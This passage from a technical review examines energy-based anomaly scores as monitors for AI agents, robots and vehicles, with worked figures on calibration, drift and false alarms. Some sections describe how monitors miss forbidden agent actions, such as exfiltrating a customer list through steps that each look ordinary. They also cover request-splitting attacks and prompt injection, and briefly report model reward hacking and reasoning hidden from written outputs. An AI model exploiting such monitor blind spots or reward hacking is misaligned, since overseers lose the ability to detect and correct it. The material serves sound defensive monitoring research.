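A developer can also train an energy model on examples labelled "permitted" or "forbidden", using the two-margin penalty described earlier. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' theorem, the best energy is then an average of the low margin for permitted inputs and the high margin for forbidden ones, weighted by how often each label appears on similar examples. This energy ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier of the policy would, so it gives no additional information about the policy.

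The monitor learns the labels' mistakes. With margins of −23 for approved inputs and −5 for forbidden ones, and a threshold halfway between them at −14, it flags an input if most labellers forbade it. Suppose labellers wrongly approve 60% of requests for a certain kind of fraud. The ideal energy for those requests is 0.6 × (−23) + 0.4 × (−5) = −15.8, which is below the threshold, so the monitor accepts all of them.

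Missing context causes the same problem even if every label is correct. Suppose an agent's logs contain the command "delete the customer table" many times. In 90% of cases the command applied to a test database, where it was permitted, and in 10% it applied to the live one, where it was forbidden. If the monitor receives only the command, the best energy is −21.2, so the monitor accepts the command even when it would delete live data.

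The monitor may also miss new kinds of violation, because the training penalty doesn't determine what energy they get. The network trained to reject cups and skyscrapers, described earlier, still accepted hamsters and mice as porcupines. A policy model trained to reject requests for help with burglary and fraud could likewise accept a request for help with stalking.

Some developers add a separate energy term for the rule, as Dai and Du describe for robots that must avoid obstacles. Adding this term to the familiarity score can let a familiar action pass even though it breaks the rule. For example, a very familiar action with an energy of −20 and a penalty of 8 for breaking a rule scores −12, while an unfamiliar but permitted action might score −9. A threshold of −10 would accept the forbidden action and flag the permitted one. A separate threshold for the rule avoids this, but then the familiarity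 score doesn't help enforce the rule.

The same standard applies to commercial products. Logical Intelligence is the vendor of an energy-based model called Kona. The company's claims would support using Kona as a monitor only if they were backed by measurements of how many violations it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, including violations unlike its training examples. Success at a puzzle such as Sudoku wouldn't be enough, because Sudoku has complete rules that a short program can check, while a rule against helping burglars is incomplete and hard to check.

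### Tool calls and sequences of actions

An AI agent can cause harm without writing harmful text, by running code, sending messages or changing files through software tools. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

Each step of a forbidden plan may be ordinary. Suppose an agent opens a customer list, compresses it and sends the file to an outside address, and the three actions have energies of −14, −13 and −12. A monitor that flags energies above −8 would accept each action, and would also accept their average of −13. A model trained on whole sequences might assign the combination a high energy, but not if the company regularly sends such files to a contractor. The monitor would need information about whether this recipient is allowed to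 have the file.

Attackers use the same weakness in conversations. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into several less harmful questions, and they distinguish guardrails that check single messages from those that check the whole session. A session-level monitor has access to all the questions, but it still needs a rule for judging them in combination.

Few studies seem to have tested energy scores on tool calls. Bach and colleagues monitored text generation, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues mainly graded users' requests. The closest result is from SelfGrader's test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. SelfGrader missed 5.3% of these attacks, while Llama Guard missed all of them. Catching such an instruction may prevent a forbidden action, but the test doesn't show whether the score would flag the action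 itself.

Researchers have tried other signals on agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to find this signal while the model runs. Unlike an energy score, a probe can use information that never reaches the logits.

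### What laboratories run

The monitors that leading laboratories describe are mostly designed to detect particular kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal system, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The list doesn't include an energy score, but this doesn't show that OpenAI tested one and rejected it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions classifiers that guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which were designed as policy monitors.

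Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also reports a growing concern at Anthropic that more of a model's thinking won't appear in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems this way. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some in production, based on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

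## What does it take to run the score in a working system?

The simplest threshold is an energy that 95% of held-out normal inputs fall below. Conformal calibration is a version of this method with a guarantee about false alarms.

### Conformal calibration

The operator scores N normal examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the score at position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

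where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use 19 successful runs for each task and set α to 5%. That gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

If the next successful run comes from the same source as these 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes the top place, a 1 in 20 chance. This holds for any scoring method, even a poor one, as long as the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

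A robot's run produces many scores, and a single high one triggers an alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each run. If they set it so that 5% of individual moments exceeded it, a run with 100 independent moments would almost always cause a false alarm.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it is not guaranteed for the particular set in use. With 19 runs, the true rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 1,000 examples, it would usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%.

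A stricter threshold can keep the false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability, as in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025). For example, setting the threshold at the highest of 45 scores gives a 90% chance that the rate is at most 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so it still applies if an operator changes the threshold later.

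These methods use only normal data, so they can't limit the share of outliers that the monitor misses. They also don't protect against an attacker who lowers the energy of an input.

### When normal data drifts

Suppose normal energies follow a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about −8.36 flags 5% of normal inputs. If a change in lighting raises every energy by 1, the same threshold flags 26%. If the change lowers every energy by 1, it flags only 0.4%. The monitor may then also miss more outliers, because their energies may have fallen too, so the drop in alarms may not be an improvement.

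In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw a severe version of this problem with robots. They calibrated detectors on successful runs in familiar conditions. They then gave one robot a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and gave another robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. In some of these tests, the detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. In simulation, moving the camera by 10 cm did not cause this problem.

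Thresholds set using successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to notice that conditions have changed and collect those runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that no such runs exist in advance for a task the robot has never attempted.

Smaller changes can also break the guarantee. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot monitor called FIPER with thresholds that should have limited false alarms to an average of 5.5%, but it flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs. Some of those runs took place in altered scenes, unlike the calibration runs. The researchers also calibrated FIPER on runs they had already used to train part of it, which the guarantee doesn't allow.

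An operator can watch for drift by tracking the share of inputs that the monitor flags. A jump from 5% to 26% shows that something has changed, but not whether normal inputs look different or outliers have become more common. Someone needs to check a sample before the monitor is recalibrated on recent inputs, because a surge of outliers would raise the threshold and the monitor could stop flagging them.

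### Most alarms are false when outliers are rare

Even a well-calibrated monitor can produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. Suppose it passes 95% of normal inputs and misses 33% of outliers, as plain energy did on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Among 1,000,000 inputs that include 1,000 outliers, it catches about 670 outliers but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs, so only about 1.3% of its alarms are real.

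Grouping alarms over time can help. Suppose each of the million inputs is a scene that the camera records in three frames, and the monitor has the same error rates on every frame. In the last row of the table, a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of recurring in the next, and a correct alarm has a 90% chance.

| Rule | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
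| Alarm on a single frame | 670 | 49,950 | 1.3 |
| Alarm on two of three frames, independent errors | 745 | 7,243 | 9.3 |
| Alarm on all three frames, independent errors | 301 | 125 | 71 |
| Alarm on all three frames, persistent errors | 543 | 31,968 | 1.7 |

Persistent errors remove almost all of the gain. They are also more realistic for video, because a shadow that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next.

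A second detector has the same limitation. If it had the same error rates as the first, their mistakes were independent, and both had to flag an input to raise an alarm, the pair would catch 449 outliers with about 2,498 false alarms, so 15% of alarms would be real. Two scores from the same logits would probably gain much less. Requiring agreement never produces more false alarms than either detector alone, but it can miss many more outliers.

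FIPER shows this trade-off in practice. One of its signals measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the robot's control network, and the other measures how widely the network's possible actions spread. Neither is an energy score. The table gives averages over five tasks, in percent. The constant threshold applies throughout a run, while the other threshold changes with time and has no guarantee.

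| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals must agree | Changes with time | 91 | 35 |
| Either signal is enough | Changes with time | 100 | 95 |
| Both signals must agree | Constant | 59 | 13 |
| Either signal is enough | Constant | 93 | 57 |

A second camera can also add little. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a camera on the robot's wrist revealed 306 of 320 failures, a fixed camera revealed 148, and the two together revealed 308.

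### Vehicles: energy for each pixel or object

A segmentation network for a vehicle labels every pixel of a camera image as road, pedestrian or another class. It produces a set of logits for each pixel, so the energy formula gives one energy per pixel. A threshold that passes 95% of normal pixels would flag about 6,550 of the 131,072 pixels in a normal 256-by-512 image. The vehicle therefore needs a rule for grouping flagged pixels, such as one that ignores small, scattered patches.

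*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021), known as PEBAL, trains the network with examples of anomalies. The network can put a pixel in an extra anomaly class, but the penalty for doing so is larger when the pixel's energy is low, so the network learns to use this class mainly for high-energy pixels. The tests use different types of anomalies from those in training.

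An object detector draws boxes around objects and produces logits for each box. VOS, the 2022 method that Isaac-Medina and colleagues later modified, computes one energy per box. To train without collected outliers, it fits a bell curve to the features of each known class, draws artificial outliers from the curve's sparse outer region, and trains the detector to give them high energy. A box is easier to act on than scattered pixels, but an obstacle the detector doesn't box gets no energy score.

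A more recent method combines pixel energy with the direction of the network's features. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, find the main directions in which the features of normal pixels vary around their average. For a new pixel, they calculate

ratio = length of the deviation along the main directions ÷ total length of the deviation

where the deviation is the difference between the pixel's features and the average. A low ratio suggests an anomaly. Suppose there are two features and only the first is a main direction. A deviation of (3, 4) has a ratio of 3/5, or 0.6. Deviations of (6, 0) and (0.6, 0) both have a ratio of 1, although the second is ten times smaller. If the smaller deviation also produces smaller logits, energy can detect an anomaly that the ratio misses.

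Zhang and colleagues use normal images to put both scores on a common scale, then weight the ratio at 0.6 and energy at 0.4. They test the combined score on a small version of MUAD, a driving dataset with marked anomalies.

| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 81.24 |
| Energy | 81.71 |
| Ratio | 82.80 |
| Energy and ratio combined | 85.39 |

The combined score needs one pass through one network, while the ensemble runs several networks. Zhang and colleagues don't report timings, so the size of the speed advantage is unknown.

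The combined score also raised visibly more false alarms than the ensemble when the threshold was set to catch 98% of anomalous pixels, a weakness the AUROC doesn't show. The researchers suspect that energy gives some difficult normal pixels very high scores. The ensemble might therefore still be the better choice for a vehicle that has to catch nearly every anomaly.

### Robots: predicting that a learned policy will fail

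Many robots now run on a learned policy, a network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. These policies often have no class logits, so researchers train a separate model to score how familiar a situation is.

Xu and colleagues' score, logpZO, uses a network that turns the features of normal observations into numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The score is the squared distance from zero, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. Half the score equals the energy of the bell curve, apart from a constant. The score does not give the density of the observation itself, which also depends on how much the network stretches or compresses the space around it.

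In their tests, the best score for each task averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, and guessing gives 50%. LogpZO was the most consistent of the scores they tried.

Huang and colleagues apply the same kind of score to short sequences. Their detector, FoMo-FD, takes four recent images and the four commands that follow them, then measures how unusual the image after the last command is, given those images and commands. The table compares wrist-camera scores on four surgical tasks, two of them simulated, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs.

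| Score | Failures caught (%) | Successful runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6 | 2.5 |
| FoMo-FD without the robot's commands | 83.4 | 3.8 |
| Prediction error of the same model | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| LogpZO | 61.9 | 2.5 |
| Vision-language model | 17.8 | 16.2 |

The 2.5% false-alarm rate is two runs out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 8.7%. On average over four training runs, FoMo-FD caught 93.4% of failures and flagged 4.7% of successes. It caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers caused deliberately but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally, and the lower figure is probably a better guide to performance in practice.

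FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds, when simulated blood covered the view, to 3.4 seconds, when the starting position was unfamiliar. Such an alarm might limit the damage, but it doesn't give advance warning.

Scores computed from one moment at a time can miss failures when the input still looks familiar. When the camera froze, it kept sending the same ordinary image, and logpZO detected only one of ten such failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for simple sensor faults like this.

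A monitor may also need the robot's task as an input. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute the density of an object's movements given the robot's state and task. They report an average AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 71.8% for Xu and colleagues' detector and 85.0% for GPT-5, but give no false-alarm rate for this benchmark. Moving a book towards the wrong compartment is an error only because the instructions name another one, and the AUROC for detecting it fell from 96.8% to 81.4% without the task information.

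Density scores can also flag unfamiliar scenes that the robot handles well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) found that the density score logpZO flagged 42% of successful runs. The paper's own score, which measures disagreement between two or more versions of the policy, flagged 19% and had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. Disagreement seems to be a better sign that the policy doesn't know what to do.

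### Does the monitor predict failure or measure time?

In many robot tests, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to a time limit. A monitor can then do well using elapsed time alone. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most successful calibration runs.

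The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, it scored 97.1%, compared with 71.2% for FIPER. In a new simulation, the clock scored 50.0% when every run had the same length and 96.5% when successful runs stopped early.

The same problem can affect energy scores, because a longer run gives a score more chances to cross the threshold. Adding up scores from the start of a run, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), makes the problem worse because the total tends to grow with time. FIPER adds up only recent scores to avoid that growth.

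Giving less credit for late alarms also helps, and the clock never significantly beat FIPER on such a measure. Another option is to compare only runs still in progress at a fixed time. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough runs to test. It therefore gave some early information about failure, but much less than its full-run results suggest.

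Alarms raised before a failure begins also need checking. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a fast monitor raised 29% to 38% of its alarms this early, compared with 7% to 21% for a slower one. Some of these alarms may be real predictions, while others may be false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason.

### What does the monitor cost to run?

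Computing energy from the logits adds only a sum over them, while using a separate model to compute the score means running that model as well. LogpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests, while a detector that samples 256 possible actions took 1.45 seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about half a metre in 0.04 seconds and 20 metres in 1.45 seconds. RC-NF raises an alarm within 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

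Römer and colleagues tested their disagreement score on real robots and measured how its accuracy changes with the amount of compute used. The version that needs the least compute makes the second policy by adding random noise to the first policy's weights.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) | Added time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One policy and a noisy copy | 68 | 29 |
| Two policies, least computation | 70 | 32 |
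| Two policies, full computation | 73 | 89 |
| Four policies, full computation | 78 | 251 |

Each decision takes about two and a half times as long with the full four-policy version as without a monitor. This version also requires training and storing the extra policies.

An operator can reduce the average processing time by running a slow detector only on inputs that a fast one flags. In the base-rate example, the energy score flags about 5% of inputs, so a 1.45-second check on those would add an average of only 0.07 seconds per input. But each flagged input would still wait 1.45 seconds, and the second check could not catch the 33% of outliers that the energy score missed.

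### What should an alarm trigger?

A classifier can abstain, but a robot or vehicle usually has to act, for example by switching to a simpler controller, stopping or asking a person. Stopping isn't always safe, since a surgical robot may be holding tissue and a car may be on a motorway.

In Zhou and colleagues' system, the robot responds to an alarm in stages. It first moves its arm back towards the starting position and tries again, which is enough if a ball has slipped from the gripper. If the instructions no longer fit the situation, for example because the drawer meant for the ball has closed, the robot pauses and asks a person or a language model for a new plan.

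In the base-rate example, the monitor raises 50,620 alarms to catch 670 outliers, or about 76 alarms for each one. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if catching one outlier justifies about 76 responses. If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, the work would take about 422 hours. A stricter threshold therefore makes sense for more burdensome responses.

### Testing the whole system

A good detection score doesn't show that a monitor makes a system safer. Even the usual measure of speed can mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines it as the average detection time over only the failures that the monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 10 of 100 failures, each after one second, and another catches the same 10 just as quickly and 80 more after three seconds. The second looks slower because its average is 2.8 seconds, although it is better in every way that matters here.

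Li and colleagues separate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the monitor adds information beyond the elapsed time and the robot's own state and movements. The second is that it relies on the camera, which researchers can test by hiding or replacing the image while keeping everything else the same. The third is that responding to its alarms improves the outcome. In their largest test of the first claim, with 1,248 simulated runs, adding a visual score raised the AUROC by 0.35 percentage points, less than the two points they had set in advance as a useful gain.

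Testing the third claim requires running the same tasks with the monitor on and off, and counting accidents, unfinished tasks and time lost to false alarms. A third set of runs with random alarms at the same rate would show whether the benefit comes from the score or just from stopping more often. Zhou and colleagues show robots recovering after an alarm and failing without one, but they don't measure how often the monitor interrupts a run that would have succeeded.
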